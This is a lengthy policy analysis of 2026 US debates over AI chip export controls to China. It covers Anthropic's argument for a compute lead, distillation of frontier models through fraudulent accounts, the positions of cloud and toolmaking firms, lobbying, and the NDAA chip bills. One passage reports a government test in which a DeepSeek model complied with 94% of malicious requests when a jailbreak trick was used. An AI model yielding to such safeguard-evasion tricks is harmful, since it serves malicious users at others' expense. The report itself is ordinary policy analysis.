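Anthropic has two replies. First, Amodei argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's gains fitted an industry-wide trend, according to McKay's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"*. American labs could copy the new methods and run them on many more chips. Second, finding better algorithms itself takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to run experiments. On this view, efficiency multiplies what a country can do with its chips, so the country with more chips stays ahead.

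The reply about copying works only if Chinese labs publish their methods, as DeepSeek did. But *2028* also reports that Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, which would make their methods harder to copy.

Even if both countries always have the same algorithms, rapid progress reduces the value of a compute lead. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026) observes that critics have moved from asking whether the controls can contain China to asking "for how long" they can delay it. For a rough estimate, suppose that a model's ability depends on compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which Amodei guessed in early 2025 was improving about fourfold a year. If China's compute also grows 2.5-fold a year, as global chip sales have, its effective compute grows tenfold a year (4 × 2.5). It then reaches America's present level after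 *t* years, where 10 to the power *t* equals the compute ratio.

| US to China compute | Chinese delay |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | none |
| 4 to 1 | about 7 months |
| 7 to 1 (Epoch AI's count by location) | about 10 months |
| 14 to 1 (the count by owner) | about 14 months |
| 100 to 1 | 24 months |

These numbers are crude, because no country puts all its chips into one model and the fourfold figure was a guess that may now be too low. If effective compute grew twentyfold a year, a ratio of seven to one would give a lead of less than eight months. But the table shows that each extra month of lead takes more compute than the last. Anthropic's target of a 12 to 24 month lead would need a ratio between 10 to 1 and 100 to 1. The company cites a study which estimates that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, which by this arithmetic is just enough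 for a 12-month lead.

### Kimi K3 and distillation

Chhabra made his estimate of a six-to-nine-month lead on July 15, 2026. Two days later, Zimmermann (2026) reported in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* that Moonshot was catching up quickly with Anthropic and OpenAI. If a Chinese lab can catch up this quickly with so few chips, the American advantage in compute seems to help less than Anthropic promised.

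Anthropic's main explanation is distillation, in which a lab sends a stronger model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This takes far less compute than working everything out from scratch. The technique is common and often legitimate, since companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The open-weight letter defends it on these grounds and says the law should deal with unlawful copying through targeted measures. Amodei agrees with that part of the letter.

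Anthropic objects to industrial-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts. Chhabra said that virtually all of China's leading labs were doing this, and that Anthropic was closing millions of the accounts involved each week. He thought the American lead could have been a year to 18 months without distillation. By his figures, distillation has cut that lead by about half. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim, although OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice.

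If Chhabra is right, distillation explains why Kimi K3 could be so good, and the model's quality doesn't show that compute is unimportant. Amodei also argues that a lab can't overtake a model by copying it, so distillation brings China to within a few months of the frontier and no further. But if distillation works this well, chip controls are less useful on their own, because a Chinese lab with few chips can still get close if it has access to Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic thinks tighter chip limits would also help against distillation, which needs some minimum of compute, but that minimum may be low.

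Supporters of the controls risk explaining away any result. If Chinese models are weak, supporters can say the controls are working, and if a strong one appears, they can say China cheated and the controls should be tighter. Both claims may be true, but the argument would be more convincing if supporters said what would count against it. A good example would be a Chinese lab reaching the frontier on Huawei's chips, without distillation or rented Nvidia hardware. Kimi K3 isn't known to be such a case.

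### What the time would be for

The third premise is weaker than the first two and gets less attention. Anthropic does give evidence that American labs take more care. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results. In a US government test using a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. So the world might well be more dangerous if Chinese labs led.

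But a lead over China improves safety only if the leading lab uses the extra time for safety work. An American lab that is a year ahead of Moonshot may be only weeks ahead of another American lab, and the race between American labs continues whatever happens to China. A lab that stops for six months of safety work also gives up six months of its lead. *2028* asks governments to close loopholes in the chip controls, stop distillation and promote American AI abroad. None of these measures obliges an American lab to use its extra time for safety. Amodei has called separately for mandatory safety tests and, since September 2026, for slower development. Those proposals do more for safety than the lead does, though a lead might make them easier to accept.

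Trying to keep China behind is also in tension with seeking its cooperation. Amodei wrote in July that safety testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part. Anthropic thinks talks go best when America is far ahead. That may be right, but Beijing would then be accepting safety rules from a government whose declared aim is to keep it behind. Amodei hopes China will cooperate anyway on shared dangers, such as AI-designed biological weapons.

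On the fourth premise, 404 Media objected that American companies also sell AI for war, and that the world needn't choose between an all-powerful American AI and an all-powerful Chinese one. This is a fair criticism of how Amodei framed the choice, but it weakens the premise less, because the premise depends only on the comparative claim that China's government would do worse things with a decisive advantage. That claim is compatible with wanting strict limits on the Pentagon.

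All four premises matter much more if decisive AI is close. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* makes this point, and also argues that progress had reached a plateau. The plateau claim hasn't held up. With help from Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as they had averaged in 2025. But the first point still holds, because a nine-month lead would matter much less if AI changed the world gradually, over decades.

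### Who gains from the controls

When Anthropic asked for a stricter diffusion rule in 2025, an Nvidia spokesperson replied that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (Newsio, *Nvidia says Anthropic is telling tall tales*, 2025). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2026 of using safety concerns to defend its business. Stokel-Walker points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026) that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheap Chinese models cut into their commercial advantage.

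Anthropic probably benefits financially when China can't buy chips, while Nvidia loses sales. A Chinese lab with less compute builds weaker models and can serve fewer customers, so it puts less pressure on Anthropic's prices. Those prices are especially important because Anthropic was preparing to go public in 2026. Selling fewer chips to China may also leave more factory space and memory for chips that Anthropic can use. Anthropic also needs Nvidia's goodwill less than OpenAI does, because it gets most of its compute from Amazon and Google.

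Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Chhabra told the Senate that the policy put national security ahead of near-term profit. He gave no figure for the lost revenue, and the policy also protects Anthropic's models from distillation, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic sacrificed.

Amodei's refusal to support a ban on Chinese open-weight models is better evidence. Such a ban would have kept Kimi K3 away from the American businesses that Anthropic sells to. He admitted that it would protect American labs from competition, "but that has never been my goal". A company that wanted only to weaken its competitors would probably have supported the ban. But much of the industry had just publicly opposed one, so supporting it would have made Anthropic very unpopular and might have achieved nothing.

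On chip exports themselves, Anthropic's argument has matched its interest since the beginning, so its consistency is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems. Like Nvidia, Anthropic could offer stronger evidence by accepting a substantial cost, but the costs of the three chip bills fall mainly on the companies that sell chips and chipmaking machines. This doesn't make Anthropic's argument wrong. Anthropic may well be completely sincere, but its argument still has to be judged on evidence about compute and Chinese factories.

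OpenAI does worse on the same test. Chip controls would hurt its Chinese rivals, but campaigning for controls would annoy Nvidia and the president, and OpenAI's public position shifted with the balance between those interests. Chinese models were getting stronger throughout 2026, so if fear of China had been driving OpenAI's lobbying, the lobbying should have intensified that summer.

### What this means for parity

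Anyone who accepts the argument for a democratic lead has to reject an equal compute ratio, because if compute is the bottleneck, equal compute means roughly equal AI. In his January 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that even if the two countries had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent and money to military uses, and its large industrial base might then give it a commanding position. In Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, China hasn't even reached parity, and its models are still a few months behind.

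The argument does allow an unequal ratio. A treaty that fixed American compute at twenty times China's would satisfy it, but China would have little reason to sign. Fixing the ratio at the present seven to one probably wouldn't be enough for Anthropic, which wants a longer lead than the current one. That is an inference, because Anthropic has stated its target in months and hasn't named a ratio.

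The conclusion changes if the lead stops mattering. The lead would matter less if powerful AI came slowly. It would also matter less if compute stopped being the bottleneck, but then a compute ratio wouldn't be worth negotiating. A treaty that limited both countries' AI development, and that inspectors could enforce, would also make the lead less important. Labs would then have time for safety work without anyone being ahead, so the third premise would no longer be a reason to refuse parity.

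The fourth premise would remain, and for Anthropic it is the main one. In his July post, Amodei ranked his fears, putting authoritarian governments using AI for military superiority or repression first, and misuse and loss of control second. Someone with the opposite ranking could accept equal compute under a strict enough ceiling, but on his stated ranking Amodei could not, even if American companies reached parity by cutting their own compute and China never bought another chip.

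## Where do cloud companies, toolmakers and trade associations stand?

Cloud companies own most of America's AI compute, and toolmakers' machines largely determine how many chips China can make for itself. A compute ratio would affect both groups directly, but neither has a view of China as definite as Anthropic's. Some cloud companies have backed a restriction that would get them more chips, and several have fought one that would cut off their supply of Chinese parts. Toolmakers earn far more from China than Nvidia now does, though the American ones would gain if Washington also restrained their Dutch and Japanese rivals. The big technology trade associations have opposed new controls more consistently than their members have.

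### Why cloud companies can go either way

When chips are scarce, cloud companies compete with Chinese buyers for them. Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic. Those stakes are worth more if Chinese labs fall behind.

Cloud companies rent out compute abroad, and Chinese companies may be among their customers. Cloud companies have to ship chips to their own foreign data centres, so a broad licence requirement can delay the centres' construction. Google and Amazon also design chips, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia, but a rule written for Nvidia's exports could cover theirs too.

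The November rule makes it harder to rent large clusters to Chinese companies, which hurts any cloud company with such customers. But its exception for buyers headquartered in the US favours American cloud companies abroad, because a Malaysian competitor may now wait months for chips that Microsoft can import without a licence.

### First call on scarce chips

Cloud companies' positions are clearest on the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal to make chipmakers fill American orders for advanced chips before foreign ones. Microsoft supported it publicly. Officials at Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staff that they also supported it, while Google and Meta took no position, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025).

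The bill would have put Microsoft and Amazon ahead of foreign customers in the queue for chips, and it would have let "trusted entities" export chips without a licence. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) reported that the bill's corporate supporters favoured this exemption, which would have made their foreign operations easier to run. The bill would also have let chips go to China if no American buyer wanted them. The two companies' support is therefore weak evidence that either wanted to hold China back.

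In practice, the bill might have worked almost like a ban. John Neuffer (2025), head of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), explained why in a letter to congressional leaders. An exporter would have had to certify that no one in the United States wanted the chips, and any American could have blocked a sale indefinitely just by signalling interest in buying them. Neuffer also objected that the bill could stop a company from moving chips between its own offices, that it covered chips for games consoles, and that it applied to more than 140 additional countries.

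These are serious objections to the drafting. But Neuffer also wrote that the bill wasn't needed to secure an adequate American supply, and two months later Nvidia's Colette Kress said that cloud capacity had sold out. During such a shortage, some American company will nearly always want the next chip, so the same conditions that gave Microsoft and Amazon a reason to support the bill would also have made Neuffer's certificate impossible to obtain.

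Amazon may have kept its support private because it buys a lot of chips from Nvidia. Google's silence is harder to explain. Google relies mainly on its own chips, so it had less to gain from priority over Nvidia's foreign customers, and it may not have wanted new limits on exporting its chips.

### What cloud companies have fought for since

In 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, met White House officials to oppose another restriction on trade with China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission wanted to ban imports of new Chinese optical transceivers, which carry data over fibre-optic cables inside data centres. Executives said American companies could need up to ten years to comply. Chinese suppliers have two-thirds of the world market,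 and Beijing could retaliate by withholding indium phosphide, a material that American transceiver makers need.

The two campaigns suggest that these companies care mainly about supply, and that their support for controls depends on whom the controls burden. Microsoft and Amazon supported a limit on Nvidia's exports that would have brought them more chips. A year later they opposed a limit on imports that would have made data centres harder to build, although officials justified both limits on grounds of national security. Google and Meta joined only the campaign against the import limit. This does not prove that the companies ignore security, because a stolen chip design and a compromised transceiver are different risks.

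Oracle's position on the 2026 chip bills is unclear. It belongs to the Business Software Alliance, as do Microsoft and OpenAI. In August 2026 the alliance wrote to Congress about the annual defence bill, the NDAA, to which senators had attached the three chip export bills that Anthropic supports. BSA (2026) objected to four provisions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting Chinese-linked equipment, but to none of the chip bills. The alliance deals mostly with software, so it may simply have left chip exports to other groups.

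Smaller companies that rent out chips, often called neoclouds, have less freedom to take sides because most depend on Nvidia for their chips. Faisal reported that on November 30, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. A neocloud that dislikes tracking could in theory buy from AMD, but it would have to persuade customers to give up the Nvidia software they use.

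### Toolmakers have more to lose today

Nvidia's licensed sales to China made up about 2% of its data centre revenue before they stopped. Toolmakers depend on China much more.

| Company | Revenue from China | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| ASML (Netherlands) | not stated | about 20% expected in 2026 |
| Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (United States) | $19 billion combined in 2025 | roughly 30% |

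ASML gave its figure to investors, according to Faisal. The American total comes from *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* in Tom's Hardware, and the share is based on an assumed combined revenue of a little over $60 billion for the three companies. Tokyo Electron, their Japanese rival, also sells to Chinese chip factories.

China's government treats toolmakers differently from Nvidia, too. It has held back imports of Nvidia's H200 partly to create demand for Chinese chips, but making those chips takes foreign machines that China can't yet replace. Nvidia therefore needs permission from both Washington and Beijing to sell in China, while toolmakers are restricted mainly by the US and its allies.

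Export controls on chips may bring toolmakers business. If Chinese companies can't import enough AI chips, China has more reason to build factories, which need equipment. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents about 80 companies, told Congress in 2025 that China's surge in chip production was a direct reaction to American export controls. ITI (2025) meant this as a warning about Chinese competition, but the same surge could mean more sales for toolmakers.

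Every machine that helps Huawei's suppliers make better chips also helps Huawei become the competitor that Huang spent years warning about. Nvidia therefore has a commercial reason to want strict controls on toolmakers and loose ones on itself, while toolmakers have a commercial reason to want the opposite.

American toolmakers also object that their competitors in allied countries face looser rules. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA cannot service equipment in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. These machines need constant maintenance and spare parts, so American companies lose business under the current rules while China can still get some of the servicing it needs.

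The MATCH Act, one of the three bills attached to the NDAA, would press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar restrictions. American toolmakers would probably like loose rules for everyone most and strict rules for Americans alone least. MATCH falls between the two, because it would restrain foreign rivals but also write limits into law that a later president couldn't relax without Congress. Lam had a more specific worry in early April 2026, when the bill included nationwide curbs on cryogenic etch tools, which Lam and Tokyo Electron make. Lawmakers had removed those curbs by mid-April, according to TrendForce.

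ASML has less to gain, because the bill targets sales the company can still make. Capstone's *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* estimates that ASML could lose up to $8 billion in Chinese revenue or have to redesign its machines without American technology. The Dutch government has objected on ASML's behalf. Negotiators later softened the bill so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, rather than face an outright ban.

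SEMI, the toolmakers' international association, has both American and foreign members. A bill that takes business from some of them and protects others leaves SEMI with no obvious position.

### The September letter and Anthropic's resignation

On September 3, 2026, ITI and other industry groups asked Congress to remove MATCH, the AI OVERWATCH Act (on export licences) and the Chip Security Act (on chip tracking) from the NDAA.

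The groups mainly argued that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology would damage trust and lead foreign customers to turn to other suppliers, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In June, for example, ITI's Mike Flynn had told the Senate that European officials already feared Washington had a "kill switch" for American cloud services and were considering a proposal to assess Europe's dependence on those services (*Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, 2026).

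This worry is reasonable, but Nvidia has since weakened it as an argument against the Chip Security Act. Flynn distinguished tracking that companies choose for commercial reasons from tracking that the government orders. Nvidia's new requirement for foreign neoclouds is formally the company's choice, but its purpose includes government audits, so foreign customers who fear American surveillance may not find the distinction reassuring.

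ITI also dislikes having Congress set technical limits. Chips improve quickly, and Curi reported that the association called the 18-month restriction in AI OVERWATCH "an eternity". Flynn wanted Congress to leave such decisions to BIS, which runs the licensing system, and to raise the bureau's budget by $215 million, or about 90%. But Flynn also told senators that companies need certainty, and BIS's rules haven't provided much since the reversals over the H20. Although laws go out of date, even a bad one might last long enough for companies to plan around it.

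ITI's argument about toolmakers is the least consistent. In June, Flynn told the Senate that unilateral American controls had limited effect because China was using machines from allied countries to make AI chips. He asked Congress to pursue joint controls with those allies. In September, ITI opposed a bill meant to bring about such controls, saying it would harm diplomacy. The two positions are consistent if allies will agree to controls without being threatened, but they have had several years to do so.

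Anthropic left ITI over the letter. An ITI spokesperson attributed the resignation to its members' "broad consensus position" that the bills should not advance. Those members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. Six months earlier, ITI had defended Anthropic when the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute. ITI wrote to the defence secretary to express concern, though without naming Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Big Tech group tells Pentagon's Hegseth they are 'concerned'* (2026). By resigning, Anthropic gave up an ally it had recently needed. The loss is modest, but it is better evidence of how much the company cared about the bills than another public statement would have been.

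### How much a letter shows about each member

"Broad consensus" can't have meant that everyone agreed, since at least one member objected strongly enough to leave. ITI was more careful in its 2025 letter, noting in a footnote that the letter gives members' collective opinions and "not the position of any one company".

That letter opposed the GAIN AI Act in September 2025. Amazon belongs to ITI, yet by November its cloud unit was reportedly telling Senate staff that it supported the bill, so inferring Amazon's view from the letter would have given the wrong answer. OpenAI's reported return to supporting controls in November 2026 also suggests that such letters are an unreliable guide to individual companies' views.

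Such gaps are likely whenever one member cares about an issue much more than the others. Export controls could decide billions of dollars of Nvidia's revenue, but they matter less to Google or Apple, which would have to quarrel with Nvidia to block a letter. A company can let the association write and privately tell a senator something else. The September letter also covered three bills at once. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, notes that the technology industry opposed all three but lobbied differently on each. A chipmaker might care about AI OVERWATCH, a toolmaker about MATCH and a cloud company about remote access, and all three companies could sign one letter.

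A trade association's letter is decent evidence that some members strongly want a result and that few others will fight them over it, but it is poor evidence of what a particular member wants. Nvidia's own lobbying against the GAIN AI Act is much stronger evidence of its views than its ITI membership is, and Google's ITI membership is very weak evidence of Google's views.

Letters from groups with narrower memberships are easier to interpret. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) represents chip companies, including Nvidia and AMD. In March 2026 it opposed the Chip Security Act, calling tracking mechanisms built into chips "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (SIA 2026). That objection weakened once Nvidia had its own tracking software in service. However, software that runs on a chip is easier to add than a new feature in its design, and smaller chip companies may have nothing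 similar.

The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of every kind, did not put chips first among its concerns. Its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) objects first to limits on share buybacks by defence contractors, and then to a change in who controls contractors' technical data. Many more of the Chamber's members sell to the Pentagon than sell AI chips to China.

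### Who is lobbying on the other side

Most of the groups campaigning for the bills neither make nor buy AI chips. Their reasons vary.

In August 2026 three conservative groups, Heritage Action, American Compass and the Foundation for American Innovation, urged House Republican leaders to keep all three bills in the NDAA. They called selling China advanced chips and tools "dangerous and shortsighted", according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026). The text of their letter, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, emphasizes the military uses of compute, including intelligence, cyber warfare and weapons. American Compass adds the economic argument that chip exports shouldn't reduce the supply for American buyers.

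FDD Action, a hawkish foreign policy group, organized a similar appeal in June from more than 20 security experts, former officials and heads of advocacy groups (FDD Action, *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions*, 2026). It focused on the Chinese Communist Party's use of AI for censorship and surveillance. Even the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, published a call for Congress to act. Scissors and Wong argued in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026) that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China.

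Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, also backs the bills. Its earlier *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* opposes H20 sales on grounds closer to the cloud companies' reasoning, arguing that selling to China leaves fewer chips for American buyers. The letter also points out that the H20 runs trained models better than even the H100 does.

Some of these groups have links to interested companies or large donors. Brad Carson, a former congressman who co-founded ARI, also helped launch Public First Action, a political group that received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026. That money didn't go to ARI, but the connection makes ARI's support for Anthropic's position less independent. The Hewlett Foundation, which has no obvious stake in chip exports, has given American Compass significant funding.

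A few companies have joined the debate for commercial reasons. GeoComply, which sells software that checks users' locations, signed a letter in June 2026 supporting the Chip Security Act, according to NBC News. If Congress requires chips to report their location, companies experienced in location checks may gain customers. Critics often point out that Nvidia profits from the policy it recommends, and GeoComply could also profit from the one it supports.

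## Who has won the fight in Washington so far?

Nvidia won almost every big decision on chip exports between May 2025 and January 2026. Since July 2026 it has mostly lost, and in early December Congress was close to writing limits on AI chip sales to China into law. Both sides have gained less than these wins suggest, because Beijing kept out most of the chips Nvidia won permission to sell, and the most prominent bill in Congress would ban sales the administration already forbids.

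| Date | Decision | Made by | Helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Halt on H20 sales | Administration | Supporters of controls |
| May 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule shelved | Administration | Nvidia |
| July 2025 | H20 sales resumed | Administration | Nvidia |
| December 2025 | GAIN AI Act dropped from the defence bill | Congress, with White House encouragement | Nvidia |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | H200 sales allowed, with conditions | Administration | Nvidia |
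| July 2026 | Three chip bills added to the Senate's defence bill | Congress | Supporters of controls |
| November 2026 | Licences required for chips in large overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Administration | Supporters of controls |
| December 3, 2026 | Last committee chairman approved the three bills | Congress | Supporters of controls |

The administration made five of these eight decisions, and a president could reverse any of the five. A law would be much harder to undo, so both sides have put a lot of effort into the annual defence bill, the NDAA.

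### How the GAIN AI Act failed

In 2025, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the GAIN AI Act into the Senate's version of the NDAA. The act would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. The Senate approved its version of the NDAA by 77 votes to 20 in October, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025), but the vote is a poor measure of support for GAIN AI because senators were voting on the whole defence bill.

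Microsoft and Amazon supported GAIN AI, but Nvidia and the main chip and technology associations lobbied against it, and the White House backed Nvidia, as Faisal reported. Negotiators left GAIN AI out when they merged the House and Senate versions of the NDAA that December.

Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so sponsors attach measures to it that might never get a vote on their own. But these measures are also easy to remove, because a small group of party leaders and committee chairmen settles the final text, mostly in private, and members then vote for or against the whole bill. An opponent only has to persuade someone whose consent the measure needs, rather than win a majority against it. White House opposition was probably enough in a Congress run by the president's party.

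Banks's GAIN AI bill was defeated, but the January 2026 rule on H200 sales did tie Chinese supply to American supply, which had been the point of the bill. The rule capped the volume going to China at 50%, measured against American sales, and required outside testing of the chips and checks on buyers. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), which carries his announcement of a successor bill, credits GAIN AI with supplying the rule's "core principles", though Banks had an obvious reason to describe a defeat this way.

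### What the new bills would do

| Bill | Main provisions | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Cleared for the NDAA |
| Chip Security Act | Tells the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the NDAA |
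| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and gives allied governments 150 days to align their own controls | Cleared for the NDAA |
| Remote Access Security Act | Gives the Commerce Department power to stop Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad | Not among the three cleared, though AI OVERWATCH has language on the same problem |

The ban in AI OVERWATCH would change little at first, because the administration already doesn't allow Blackwell sales to China. But it would stop the president from reversing that policy. If the 18 months start when he signs the NDAA this month, the ban will last until about June 2028. To offer China Blackwell chips in a compute agreement before then, the president would have to ask Congress to change the law.

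The bill would still allow H200 sales, but as Banks described it in July, the Commerce Department would first have to certify that a sale wouldn't reduce American supply or divert factory capacity. This revives GAIN AI's idea in a form that chipmakers should find easier to accept, because Commerce, rather than rival buyers, would decide whether American supply was at risk, and Commerce has already approved H200 sales.

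The 30-day review may also be weaker than it sounds. If it works like the review of foreign arms sales, Congress would have to pass a resolution to block a sale, and would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Congress has never stopped an arms sale that way. A month's notice would still give opponents time to object publicly, which might deter an administration that had doubts about a sale.

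Negotiators loosened the MATCH Act's limits on etching machines and servicing. The December version of the Chip Security Act would accept inventory monitoring as an alternative to location tracking, which should ease the Semiconductor Industry Association's (SIA) complaint about untested mechanisms built into chips.

The November rule covers rented compute only by regulating the chips that go into a data centre, whereas the Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce regulate the rental directly. Senator Dave McCormick backed related language in AI OVERWATCH, so that bill could give Commerce some of this power even if the Remote Access Security Act does not pass.

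The three cleared bills have been in the Senate's version of the NDAA since July. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the NDAA (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Party leaders in both houses then agreed to include the chip bills in the final text. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, still had not signalled his support. He did so on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators expected to publish the final text within days. Both houses would then have to pass it, and the president would have to sign it.

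### What the lobbying totals count

The largest figure for Nvidia's campaign is nearly $10.5 million, from CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (December 1, 2026), which says Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped run the effort. The effort included work by the SIA, where Teter has long been a board member, so the total isn't Nvidia's spending alone.

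Turner (2026), in *Brian Mast*, retells the CBS report and writes that in 2025 Nvidia spent nearly $5 million on lobbying and the SIA spent $1.8 million, of which $250,000 went to outside firms. These amounts total about $6.8 million, which leaves $3.7 million unexplained. The difference may be spending from other years.

Even the smaller amounts probably overstate what the companies spent on chip exports, because lobbying filings list the subjects a company raised but don't divide the cost among them. At the Senate hearing on December 3, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against Banks's bill. That is roughly Nvidia's total lobbying spending for 2025. The SIA's $1.8 million was the most it had ever spent in a year, but that total also includes lobbying on other issues.

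Nvidia spent about $5 million on lobbying in 2025, an amount it takes in about every six minutes at its latest quarterly revenue. Anthropic gave about four times as much, $20 million, to Public First Action in February 2026. The two sums measure different things, because Public First Action is a political group that supports AI regulation in general, and lobbying totals leave out such gifts. Lobbying filings alone therefore miss most of the money Anthropic is known to have spent on politics.

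Nvidia's access to officials probably mattered more than the money. Turner reports that its lobbying staff grew from 4 in 2022 to 34. According to three unnamed sources Turner cites, Teter spoke with senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. A former SIA official said that Teter had co-opted the association to fight tighter controls, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the SIA "a very vocal advocate on loosening controls". If the former official is right, the SIA's letters may reflect Nvidia's views far more than those of the association's smaller members.

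Nvidia still had this access in the autumn of 2026. Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, attended a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping in September. A week later Huang was due at the White House to discuss AI with President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies were then asking the administration to get the chip provisions removed from the NDAA. The same approach had worked against GAIN AI the year before.

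### The Megaspeed investigation

The US government suspects Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under criminal investigation, of helping China get chips barred by export controls. In November, reports emerged that Huang had had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. He resigned on November 12.

Nobody has proved these suspicions in public. Beijing denies that the woman is a spy, and Huang told senators he doesn't believe she is one. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department hadn't reached a conclusion about her (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). According to Trump, Blanche also confirmed that the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. The department has subpoenaed Nvidia, but as a witness (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia’s Tim Teter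 faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*).

Some observers think the story suited Nvidia's opponents too well. In *NVIDIA Board Reinstates Jensen Huang*, Tsai (2026) found conflicting accounts of whether Nvidia had broken any export rules. He noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and China hawks in the government had their own reasons to want Huang gone. Those motives don't show that any of them were involved in the reporting, and Tsai thought there was some substance to the affair.

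Congress moved ahead before the investigation finished. On the day Huang resigned, Speaker Johnson told reporters he favoured limiting China's access and saw a "developing consensus" in Congress, The Korea Times reported. His position mattered because the Speaker has a large say in what goes into the final NDAA. By then, members of both parties were pressing for all four chip bills.

Lawmakers also turned on Lutnick, whose department enforces the controls. They complained that the administration had refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist. In a letter published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell accused him of failing to protect national security. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that White House officials were discussing whether to push him out. Within a few days, Nvidia had lost its chief executive,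 and Lutnick, its best-known contact in the cabinet, was in trouble.

Huang returned within eleven days. Nvidia's board had publicly ruled this out but reversed itself on November 23 after pressure from Trump, investors and employees, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026). Trump took credit for the decision, saying "I believe my intervention was very important." Nvidia's shares, which had lost almost half their value since their October peak, jumped 33% when the market opened.

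The reinstatement pleased investors, but it may have hurt Nvidia in Congress. Until then, critics of the company could mostly accuse the administration of lax enforcement, but now the president had publicly helped restore a chief executive whom several committees were investigating. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said this "underscores the need for Congress to act". Nvidia also made concessions, looking for a chief compliance officer and agreeing to let an independent investigation of the affair continue, as Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*.

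### The hearings

House members interviewed Huang behind closed doors on December 1 and Teter the next day. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had named Teter as the executive with whom "the buck stops" on export compliance. Teter had also directed Nvidia's lobbying on export rules. It isn't improper for one executive to have both roles, but it doesn't help Nvidia when it asks Congress to trust it.

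On December 3 Huang dropped his earlier assurances and told the Senate Banking Committee he now believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). He added that the supply chain was complicated because Nvidia sells chips to other companies, which build them into computers. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of having lied to the public and to investors to justify his sales to China. No court or agency is known to have made such a finding.

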